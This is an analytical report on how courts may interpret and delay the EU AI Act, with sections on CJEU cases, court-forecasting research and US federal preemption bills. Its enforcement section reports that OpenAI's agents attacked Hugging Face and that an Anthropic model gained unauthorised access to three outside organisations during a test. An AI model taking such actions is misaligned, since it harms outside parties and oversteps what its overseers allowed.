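| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
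| Ban on tools for fake nude images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Models that were on the market before the general-purpose duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The changes come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards for companies were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and in March the Parliament backed one by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law firm White & Case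 explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that legislators separated the AI changes from a wider package to beat the August deadline, which they did by six days.

The law firm Cooley reports that industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the AI Act's timetable. They won sixteen extra months for most high-risk uses without going to court. By comparison, Amazon's lawsuit under the Digital Services Act won the company about seven months' relief from one duty.

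### The remaining ways into court

Nobody can now ask the CJEU directly to annul the original act. The two-month limit, including the Court's standard extensions, ran out in early October 2024, and no government appears to have brought a challenge in that time. The separate period for challenging the omnibus's own provisions ended in October 2026.

A developer can still sue over a Commission decision addressed to it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. EU judges normally either uphold or annul a decision, but they can also lower or raise these fines. The risk of a higher fine gives a company with a weak case some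 reason not to sue.

In the same suit, the developer may argue under Article 277 of the treaty that the provision of the AI Act the decision is based on is itself unlawful. If the judges agree, they annul the decision but not the provision. The provision remains law, though the Commission could hardly keep using it against other companies.

Most other litigants will depend on preliminary rulings. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, so a bank or employer that objects to an order has to start in a national court and ask it to refer a question to the EU Court of Justice.

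The omnibus changed how disputes over some of the most important products reach the EU courts. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some fields, such as policing and banking. If the AI Office penalises OpenAI over ChatGPT, OpenAI can therefore go straight to the General Court, without spending years in a national court arguing about whether to refer a question.

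### Terms that judges will have to define

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since the most advanced models change every few months, a developer could argue that last year's model no longer qualifies.

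The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Digital Markets Act contains a similar presumption about gatekeepers, which Bytedance failed to rebut in the General Court. If the Court of Justice upholds that ruling, developers will probably find the AI Act's presumption hard to rebut too. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, but must then prove its case without the presumption. Such cases will become more likely as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

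The new ban on tools for fake nude images also contains an open-ended term. The ban covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Judges may have to decide how much filtering is adequate. But legislators seem to have written the ban with a court challenge in mind, since they defend it in the preamble as a justified limit on freedom of expression, partly because it excludes cartoons and images that the person shown has consented to. Minnesota's definition of "nudify" does not mention consent, which gives xAI an argument there that it would not have in Europe.

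The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is harder to classify because it is not law. The Commission published it in July 2025, after independent experts drafted it with advice from companies and others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. It explains how developers can meet the act's general duties, for instance by describing what a safety framework should contain. A developer can cite its compliance with the code as evidence that it has obeyed the act, and the Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. But the omnibus's preamble says such codes have "limited legal effect". Unlike official technical standards, they do not create a presumption that a developer has complied with the act.

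The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make the code binding throughout the EU. If the Commission had used that power, companies might have asked the General Court to annul the measure. Courts could still examine the code indirectly. In *FBF* (2021), a case on banking guidelines, the Court of Justice held that nobody could seek the annulment of non-binding guidelines, but that it could rule on their validity if a national court asked. In a dispute over a fine, the judges would measure the developer's conduct against the act, so whether the developer had followed the code would not decide the case.

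### The first enforcement test

In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concern two incidents from the summer: the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and a test in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered some documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

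A month earlier, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that it was time for developers to get "their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has few people for such work, with only 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

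Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report and the Commission's reply that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies have a good textual argument that it does not. The act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use only for research before release.

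The Commission's best argument is that the duty to assess systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's "development". On that reading, a laboratory selling advanced models in Europe must also control what its next model does during testing. The companies could reply that the word refers only to how they made the models they already sell. The Commission's case is much stronger if the agents ran on a model then on the European market, and rather weak if they ran on an unreleased prototype.

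The timing could also help OpenAI. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, shortly before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. The EU's Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and OpenAI could argue that no fine applied in July. The Commission might answer that the duties had already applied for almost a year, but its case would be stronger if it found a failure that continued after 2 August or an incomplete answer to its October requests.

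The companies have had little to challenge so far. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice held that a company may contest only an act that changes its legal position, and that opening proceedings and sending formal objections do not. It is less certain whether a company could contest a request for information under the AI Act. A court might well treat such a request as binding, because the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply.

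A decision that OpenAI could clearly challenge would name the company, find that it broke a particular article, give reasons, and impose a fine or some other obligation. It might order the company to isolate its test environments by a set date or to withdraw a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company could challenge the final decision in court, but it would have to obey in the meantime unless a judge suspended the decision.

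A recall would give the company the best grounds for suspension. The Commission can refund a fine if it loses, but it can't restore a year of lost sales if the model has since become obsolete. Even a small fine could matter to other developers if the General Court used the case to decide how far the research exclusion reaches.

### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

The Court of Justice has already made rules for AI under older laws. In one German case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, sent it a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

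The Court rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating a probability of repayment is itself a "decision" if the lender relies heavily on it. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An agency may therefore produce decisive scores only under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, if employers nearly always follow the ranking.

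*Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) dealt with what the person may then learn. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the agency's interest against hers.

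The Court of Justice took 25 months to answer the German court's questions, which it received in October 2021, and 35 months to answer the Austrian court's, which it received in March 2022. A 1995 directive had contained a similar restriction on automated decisions, but the first major ruling on the idea came 28 years later.

People can already rely on the Court's ruling in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* to get an explanation of a decision, at least where the decision is automated in the sense that the Court gave the word. The AI Act has its own right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision with serious effects. But people probably can't use that right until December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems now apply only from then.

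### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, published an article saying that the singer Kozsó still dreamed of keeping dolphins in an aquarium beside Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article, it gave a detailed answer. The publisher sued, relying on the right that the 2019 Copyright Directive gives press publishers over the online use of their articles.

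The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) sets out the Hungarian court's four questions:

1. Does a chatbot communicate an article to the public when its answer partly matches the text?
2. Does training a language model reproduce the articles used?
3. If so, does the directive's exception for text and data mining allow this?
4. If a user's instruction refers to an article and the chatbot displays part of it, has the chatbot's provider reproduced it?

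Google replied that the answer mentioned only some facts from the publisher's articles, and that most of it was "hallucination", or text the chatbot had invented. It also argued that the answer reached no new public, since anyone online could read the original. At the hearing in March 2026, a judge asked about the risk that models memorise text. Google's lawyer accepted that this risk cannot be completely ruled out with statistical systems but said there was no evidence of it here, Courthouse News reported.

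In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar proposed that the Court refuse to answer the two questions on training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles at issue, and he did not consider training an "online use" of them anyway.

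Advocate General Szpunar's view favours AI developers. He thinks the exception for text and data mining generally covers AI training. The exception lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. But he warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that on hypothetical matters he would sometimes express "a provisional view only".

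Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on chatbot answers. Gemini can look up web pages while answering and base its text on them. Szpunar would ask whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. He would also ask whether its answer merely reports the facts or recognisably reuses the article's wording, so that the reader no longer needs the original. The publisher's right protects the form of expression, not the news itself. Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them.

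The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel argues in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026) that the opinion has a thin economic basis. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with Google, which he says no competition authority has found. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had warned before the opinion that a rash ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy that favours large foreign companies. Both objections concern how licensing would work, which a court is badly placed to investigate when it has to interpret one article of a directive.

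The opinion does not bind the Court, and the case has been under deliberation since 3 November, according to Digital Policy Alert. In the two credit-score cases, the judgment came between five and nine months after the opinion. At that pace, the judgment in this case would come between April and late July 2027, which fits the estimate in Mondaq (2025) of no ruling before 2027.

If the judges follow Szpunar and do not rule on training, Europe's largest copyright question about AI will stay open, though national courts have begun to answer it. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' opt-outs from text and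 data mining. Any ruling on what the older copyright directive allows would therefore change what the AI Act requires in practice, even if no judge interprets the Act itself.

### Strike down, narrow or extend?

Judges are unlikely to strike down a main part of the AI Act. The starting estimate for laws of this kind was 15 percent, but the act's content suggests a lower figure, perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Most of its duties resemble those in the Digital Services Act, which the General Court has upheld. The 2009 ruling against Ireland also gave the legislature wide room to harmonise the market, which makes it harder to argue that the EU lacked the power to adopt the act. The rules most vulnerable to a Charter challenge are probably those that let police use facial recognition in public places, because the Court reviews surveillance strictly. Striking down those rules would remove an exception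 to a ban but would not change developers' duties.

A ruling that narrows the act is more likely, at perhaps one in four, because the Commission may soon test the research exclusion against two companies that can afford to contest its wording in detail. A ruling that the act covers nothing inside a laboratory until release would exempt the riskiest stage of frontier development. The Commission's individual decisions are more vulnerable than the act itself, as they were in Garot's data.

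A broad reading that extends someone's duties is the most likely outcome, and the chance of one during the life of the act is probably better than even. The Court did this with the GDPR in both credit-score cases, reasoning each time that a narrower reading would leave people without protection. The count of 24 technology laws understates the influence of European judges because it has no category for such rulings. It lists the GDPR as untested, even though the Court has added considerably to companies' duties under it.

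Still, legislators can change a rule before any judge reaches it. From February 2025, the AI Act required companies to ensure their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Lawyers could have argued for years about what counted as sufficient. The omnibus replaced this duty with a milder one, to take measures that support such understanding. That change took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal, whereas the Court of Justice takes, on average, more than twice as long to answer a question from a national court.

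## How well can court decisions be predicted?

Researchers have tested forecasts of court decisions for more than twenty years, mostly on the US Supreme Court. Their results give some idea of how far to trust forecasts such as a one-in-four chance that judges will narrow the AI Act, or a chance below 2 percent that a California judge will freeze frontier development.

Predictions about court decisions can cover whether anyone sues, when the court decides, who wins, or what rule the judgment sets. Nearly all the research is about who wins, because that is the easiest to score. Whether anyone sues and when the court decides are harder to study, because a dispute that never becomes a lawsuit leaves no docket. As a rough guide, 14 of 24 new technology laws faced a challenge, and a dispute over such a law has a 45 percent chance of ending within three years. Researchers have studied the rules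 that judgments set the least, although these often matter most to everyone outside the case.

### Experts against a statistical model

*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes a contest to predict the decisions in cases argued in the Supreme Court's 2002–03 term. One entrant was a statistical model built from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used six facts about each new case: the court it came from, its subject, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The model had a separate decision tree for each justice. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree, for example, predicted that she would vote to reverse a liberal ruling. It made that prediction in both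 of the term's affirmative-action cases, because the six facts were the same in each, and was right in only one.

Eighty-three legal experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a justice, also forecast cases in their own fields before the hearing, using any information they liked. The model got 75 percent of 68 cases right, while the experts' individual predictions were right 59 percent of the time. Using the experts' majority view in each case raised their score to about 65 percent at best. The model and the experts predicted individual justices' votes about equally well, but the experts were bad at predicting O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. The experts did better than the model on technical questions about the courts' own powers, where the details of a statute or precedent probably mattered more.

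Neither side was compared with the simpler method of guessing reversal every time. The Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to take those it thinks a lower court got wrong. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) report that 63 percent of cases over 35 recent terms ended in reversal. Their model correctly predicted 70.2 percent of about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, using only earlier terms to predict each new one.

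Always guessing reversal would have been right in only about 40 percent of those cases, because the Court affirmed more often for most of its history. But guessing whichever outcome had been more common over the previous ten years would have been right 67.5 percent of the time. The model's roughly 1,500 variables therefore improved on that second rule by less than three percentage points. The model also did worse relative to both rules after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

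### What language models add

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained an open language model on briefs, lower-court rulings and hearing transcripts from the terms that began between 2010 and 2023. He then tested it on the 2024–25 term and reran the older models on the same term. The table also includes FantasySCOTUS, an online league whose players predict the justices' votes.

| Forecaster, 2024–25 term | Cases right | Votes right |
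|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's language model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 76% | 81% |
| Two-century model, using facts known at the hearing | 73% | 68% |
| 2002 model, adapted | 72% | 68% |
| Always guess reversal | 73% | 65% |

The language model got 46 of 56 cases right, five more than the simple guess. With so few cases, the 95 percent range for its accuracy runs from about 70 to 90 percent, so its lead could be luck. It identified only seven of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed, and one it missed was the unanimous ruling upholding the TikTok law. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it predicted that Justices Thomas and Alito would vote against Texas's age-check law, but both voted to uphold it. Stiglitz suspects that the model relied too heavily on conservative justices' habit of using the First Amendment against regulation. The TikTok and *Paxton* cases were probably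 the term's closest to the disputes over AI laws.

General-purpose models can do about as well without special training. Stiglitz cites a study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which several of these models correctly predicted between 76 and 82 percent of cases from the 2023–24 term, slightly below the human crowd. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on every case argued in the following term. They concluded that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' skill, because much of their success in predicting individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. Newer models may be better, but a fair test needs rulings that were not in their training data.

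Blackman, who helped build the two-century model and founded FantasySCOTUS, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that AI had "completely obliterated all of our work". Justice Sonia Sotomayor thinks that AI's ability to foresee rulings "shows we're way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. Stiglitz's model predicted 86 percent of her votes correctly, a rate it matched only for Justice Jackson.

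### Strasbourg and the ordinary courts

The best-known European studies concern the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that software analysing the text of 584 cases identified whether the judges had found a violation with 79 percent accuracy. But the text came from the published judgments, where judges may stress the facts that support their decision, so the software could have relied on wording that reflected the outcome. In a larger study in 2020, Masha Medvedeva and colleagues reached 75 percent on average, but only 58 to 68 percent when they trained on older cases and tested on later ones. In a 2023 survey of more than 150 papers on predicting judgments, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride found that only about 7 percent actually forecast them.

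*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only the documents on file at each stage of 102,721 American civil cases. Its model chose between a plaintiff's win, a plaintiff's loss and a settlement, and was right 61 percent of the time. Always guessing a loss would have been right 44 percent of the time. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90 percent chance, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time.

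Injury cases were the most predictable, while intellectual property cases and cases involving companies were among the least. Predictions about the AI copyright suits therefore call for caution, and so, to some extent, do predictions about chatbot injury cases, because these injuries are not routine accidents. Once Lera and colleagues accounted for a case's length, forecasts did not become more certain as filings accumulated, and long cases were harder to predict from the start. The huge docket in the New York Times' suit against OpenAI therefore doesn't make the result easier to predict.

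### Calibration and the Brier score

Counting right and wrong answers ignores how confident the forecaster was. A forecaster is calibrated if events she calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

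Suppose a forecaster gives the state an 80 percent chance of winning each of ten AI cases, and the state wins eight. Each win adds 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and each loss adds 0.8 squared, or 0.64. The total is 1.6, which divided by ten cases gives her a Brier score of 0.16. A rival who was certain that the state would win all ten picked the same winners, but his two mistakes add one point each, so his score is 0.20. Someone who said 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

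Stiglitz's model also scored 0.16 on its 56 cases. Petitioners, the parties who ask the Supreme Court to reverse, have historically won at least 66 percent of the time, according to Feldman's *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (2026). Giving reversal a 66 percent chance in every case would have scored 0.20, so the model did only modestly better. Its probabilities were still useful, because it was right in every case in which it gave an outcome at least a 75 percent chance.

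One ruling can't show that a probability was wrong. Even if judges annulled a main part of the AI Act, an earlier estimate that this had a 5 to 10 percent chance of happening might have been reasonable. Checking whether someone's forecasts about AI law are calibrated would require dozens of final rulings, and courts have issued only a handful.

### What the markets knew about tariffs

On a prediction market, a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and sells for 25 cents implies about a 25 percent chance of that event. Traders bet more than $10 million on whether the Supreme Court would uphold President Trump's emergency tariffs. On the morning of the hearing, 5 November 2025, they gave the government about a 40 percent chance. The implied chance fell as low as 18 percent while the government's lawyer was speaking, then settled near 25 percent. The Court ruled against the government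 in February 2026.

Adler's *One Question, Two Tariffs* compares the prediction market Polymarket with the forecasters at his own company, Good Judgment. In early February the forecasters put the chance that the government would lose on the main group of tariffs at around 80 percent, while Polymarket prices implied a chance in the mid-70s. The Brier scores would be 0.04 for the forecasters and about 0.06 for Polymarket, but a gap that small in a single case means almost nothing.

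Adler's more useful point is about the wording of the question. The two groups of tariffs in the case rested on different orders, and the Court could have upheld one and struck down the other. Good Judgment asked about each group separately, while Polymarket sold one contract for both. A bet on an AI case could easily have the same flaw. A contract on xAI's appeal over training-data disclosure, for example, would pay the same whether the judges settled the free-speech question in California's favour or only refused an injunction.

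### Hearings, opinions and injunctions

Soon after he joined the Supreme Court, Roberts studied 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions at the hearing lost 86 percent of the time. Some of those losses may have been predictable from the briefs alone. To measure what the hearing adds, Stiglitz trained one version of his model with transcripts and another without them. The transcripts clearly improved the forecasts overall, but they helped a great deal with Jackson and Sotomayor and hardly at all with Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

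Hearings can also mislead people about how a court will rule. Feldman cites *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone-location records. After the hearing, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to let police keep using the warrants at issue. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, a result one account called somewhat surprising.

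The best public signal of how the EU's Court of Justice will rule is usually the Advocate General's opinion. Lawyers often say that the Court follows it in 70 to 80 percent of cases, though the figure depends on what counts as following. A 2016 study of annulment actions by Carlos Arrebola and colleagues found that the Court was about 67 percent more likely to annul an act, at least in part, if the Advocate General had recommended annulment. The opinion may not have caused the result, since the judges read the same file, but the correlation is enough for forecasting.

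The Court has departed from Advocates General's opinions in some of the most important technology cases. In *Tele2/Watson*, the Advocate General would have allowed blanket data retention under strict safeguards, but the Court did not. In *Russmedia*, Advocate General Szpunar advised that a marketplace need not check advertisements before publishing them, and the Court held the opposite. Szpunar also wrote the opinion in the pending case *Like Company v Google*. It seems reasonable to put the chance that the Court will follow his main proposals there at about 70 percent.

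An American judge who grants a preliminary injunction is also making a forecast, because the judge must consider whether the challenger is likely to win. Good figures on how often that forecast matches the final ruling are hard to find. Of the five preliminary blocks on state child-safety laws compared earlier, only NetChoice's in Texas fully survived in the higher courts. According to a Brennan Center count reported by Source NM, the Supreme Court sided with the Trump administration in about 80 percent of emergency applications over one year, blocking more than 20 temporary lower-court orders. Those emergency rulings were not final either, so neither figure measures how often preliminary rulings match final ones.

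A judge's reasons for granting or denying an injunction are a better guide to whether a law will survive than the decision itself. Kavanaugh's vote on Mississippi's law and the Minnesota trial judge's ruling against xAI both rested on grounds other than whether the laws were valid, so neither suggests that the law at issue will survive.

### How sure to be about an AI case

In the study by Lera and colleagues, the strongest predictor of a case's outcome was the outcome of similar earlier cases. AI disputes have few close matches, and lawyers argue over which old cases count as similar. In xAI's California appeal, for example, the choice of comparison determines which of three free-speech tests applies. Stiglitz warns that his model may be unstable on rare subjects, and it seems to have predicted reversal by default when it had little evidence. Forecasting is harder still in Europe because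 the EU's Court of Justice publishes no votes or dissents, so nobody can study its judges individually, as Americans study theirs.

A forecast of who will win a contested AI case already before a court should usually stay between about 25 and 75 percent. A more extreme number needs a specific reason, such as a closely matching precedent. The nonprofits' request to freeze frontier development justifies a forecast below 25 percent, because they would have to overcome several separate obstacles to win.

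Forecasts of the legal rule a court will adopt deserve less confidence. Martin and colleagues wrote in 2004 that a statistical model could predict legal principles only if researchers had a reliable way to code the arguments in a large number of past cases. Language models could now do much of that coding. *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion* (2026) tries something similar. It compares the justices' questions at hearings with their decisions in the 2025–26 term and finds that how closely they matched varied a lot.

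Until such methods improve, the best way to check a forecast is to split it into parts. Suppose someone gives California a 70 percent chance of winning xAI's appeal and, if it wins, a 50 percent chance that the judges will apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. The chance that California wins under *Zauderer*, the ruling that would most help it defend its frontier-model law, is then 35 percent.

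## When could binding rules on advanced AI take effect?

Dates, like outcomes, are easier to forecast in parts. A rule on advanced AI becomes legally secure only after several separate waits, and there are records of how long most of them last. In months, the settlement date is:

S = A + p + c + t₁ + t₂ + t₃

Here A is the adoption date, p is the time from adoption to application, and c is the time from application to the first challenge. The last three terms are the time the dispute spends in the first court, on appeal and in the US Supreme Court. c is negative if somebody sues before the duties begin, and a court's term is zero if the case never reaches it.

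The enforcement date is E = A + p + g + b, where g is any grace period before an authority can penalise a breach and b is the delay that a preliminary injunction adds. If no judge grants an injunction, b is zero and the lawsuit doesn't change the enforcement date.

### Three worked examples

The examples are a federal frontier-model statute, a state frontier-model law that a company challenges before it applies, and a European Commission fine under the AI Act. The adoption dates are assumptions. The federal example uses the timetable in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bipartisan bill. Each cell gives low, middle and high figures in months, and † marks a judgement.

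| Stage | Federal statute, signed 1 July 2027 | State law, signed 1 June 2027 | Commission fine, 1 October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption to application | 12 / 12 / 12 | 7† / 7† / 7† | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Application to challenge | −11† / −9 / 0† | −6† / −1† / 0 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Injunction dispute before the main case | 0† / 0† / 0† | 0† / 14 / 18 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| First court | 7 / 14† / 34 | 7 / 14† / 34 | 8 / 33 / 50 |
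| Appeal | 11 / 11 / 16 | 12 / 12 / 16 | 2 / 26† / 34 |
| US Supreme Court | 4† / 12 / 15† | 4† / 4† / 15† | None |
| Total | 23 / 40 / 77 | 24 / 50 / 90 | 12 / 61 / 86 |
| Settlement date | June 2029 / November 2030 / December 2033 | June 2029 / August 2031 / December 2034 | October 2028 / November 2032 / December 2034 |

The three examples apply only if somebody sues. Ten of the 24 technology laws counted earlier never faced a challenge to their validity, so a real statute could be secure much sooner.

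In the federal example, opponents sue three months after the signing, as they typically have before. The trial judge then has nine months before the main duties begin, so the example leaves out a separate dispute over an injunction. The 14 months for the trial court is the least certain figure in the column. A free-speech challenge rarely needs a full trial, which takes a median of 34 months. But it also rarely ends as fast as the median civil case, because many civil cases settle or fail early.

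Past disputes provide a rough check on the low, middle and high federal cases, which assume 22, 37 and 65 months in court. The corrected median for earlier technology laws was 42 months. Based on that record, about 18 percent of disputes end within 22 months and 27 percent last longer than 65, so the chance that the actual time in court would fall between the low and high cases is only about 55 percent.

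The state dispute takes longer because the challenger sues late, as xAI did in California and Minnesota. A company that sues late needs an injunction, and judges may then consider the law twice, first provisionally and then fully. The middle case allows two months for the first ruling and twelve for the appeal, and assumes that the trial judge waits for the appeals court before continuing.

An injunction also matters more for when the state can enforce its law. Suppose there is a one in three chance that a judge blocks the law in February 2028, and an even chance that the appeals court lifts the block a year later. Both numbers are judgements, and states did better in the recent child-safety appeals than the second number assumes. The attorney general then has a two in three chance of being able to act against the challenger from January 2028, a one in six chance of having to wait until February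 2029, and a one in six chance of having to wait until at least August 2031, when she can act only if the state wins. If the injunction protects only the company that sued, every other developer must comply from January 2028. For the federal statute, a one in five chance of a block seems reasonable, since its challengers would have had less reason to hurry and the judge would have had more time to study the law.

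The Commission's fine is the first penalty, so in that example the enforcement date comes five years before the settlement date in the middle case. The low case assumes that the General Court moves as fast as it did for Bytedance and that nobody appeals. The high case follows *Google Shopping*. A fine in 2027 would be quick. The Commission took almost two years to fine X after opening formal proceedings in December 2023, and by early December 2026 it had not opened any against an AI developer. The chance of a fine on a model developer in 2027 is perhaps 15 percent, and the easiest ground would be an incomplete answer to a request for information.

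The first court's speed affects the settlement date more than any other input. Changing it from its low to its high value, with the other inputs held at their middle values, moves the date by 27 months in both American examples and by 42 months in the European one. In the state example, the injunction dispute has the second-largest effect, at 18 months, and the appeals court's speed moves the date by only four. The injunction matters most for the enforcement date. The federal example depends entirely on whether Congress adopts a statute.

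### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

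The sponsors presented this partly as a way to extend the state laws nationwide. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois by making similar duties national, and would let state attorneys general enforce them. The draft would displace California's training-data law, which xAI is fighting, without replacing it. The three-year limit was meant to force Congress to return to the subject and consider, among other things, what courts had decided by then. But only about 45 percent of past disputes over technology laws ended within three years of the first challenge, so the bar would more likely than not have expired before the courts had finished with it.

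States would probably fail if they argued that Congress lacked the power to displace their laws. The law firm MBHB agrees, because the Supreme Court reads Congress's power over commerce broadly. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026), which examines a White House blueprint for federal legislation, predicts that states will instead argue that their laws govern the use of AI and not its development. Use and development are hard to separate, since companies train later models on their customers' conversations. Courts could therefore spend years interpreting a preemption clause that depends on this distinction.

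The second version of the bill mostly avoids that problem. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced this version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It bars states indefinitely from imposing new duties on developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported the bill after this change. California's training-data law would probably survive because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

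The federal duties depend on a developer's size. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of a serious safety incident within 72 hours. Developers that also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The very largest must let a licensed private organisation assess their safety measures continuously. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, puts about five companies in that group.

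The bill's ban on state duties has no starting date, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill. The duty to publish a federal safety framework begins a year later. The continuous assessments begin a year after the department licenses the first organisation able to do them, and the department has 180 days just to write the licensing rules. California's SB 53 could therefore be unenforceable for up to a year before the most similar federal duty began. California would have one decent argument against this. The bill forbids states to enforce laws that impose "new" obligations, and SB 53's obligations already exist. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 as a target, but a judge would have to apply the bill's text, not the summary, so the state might win.

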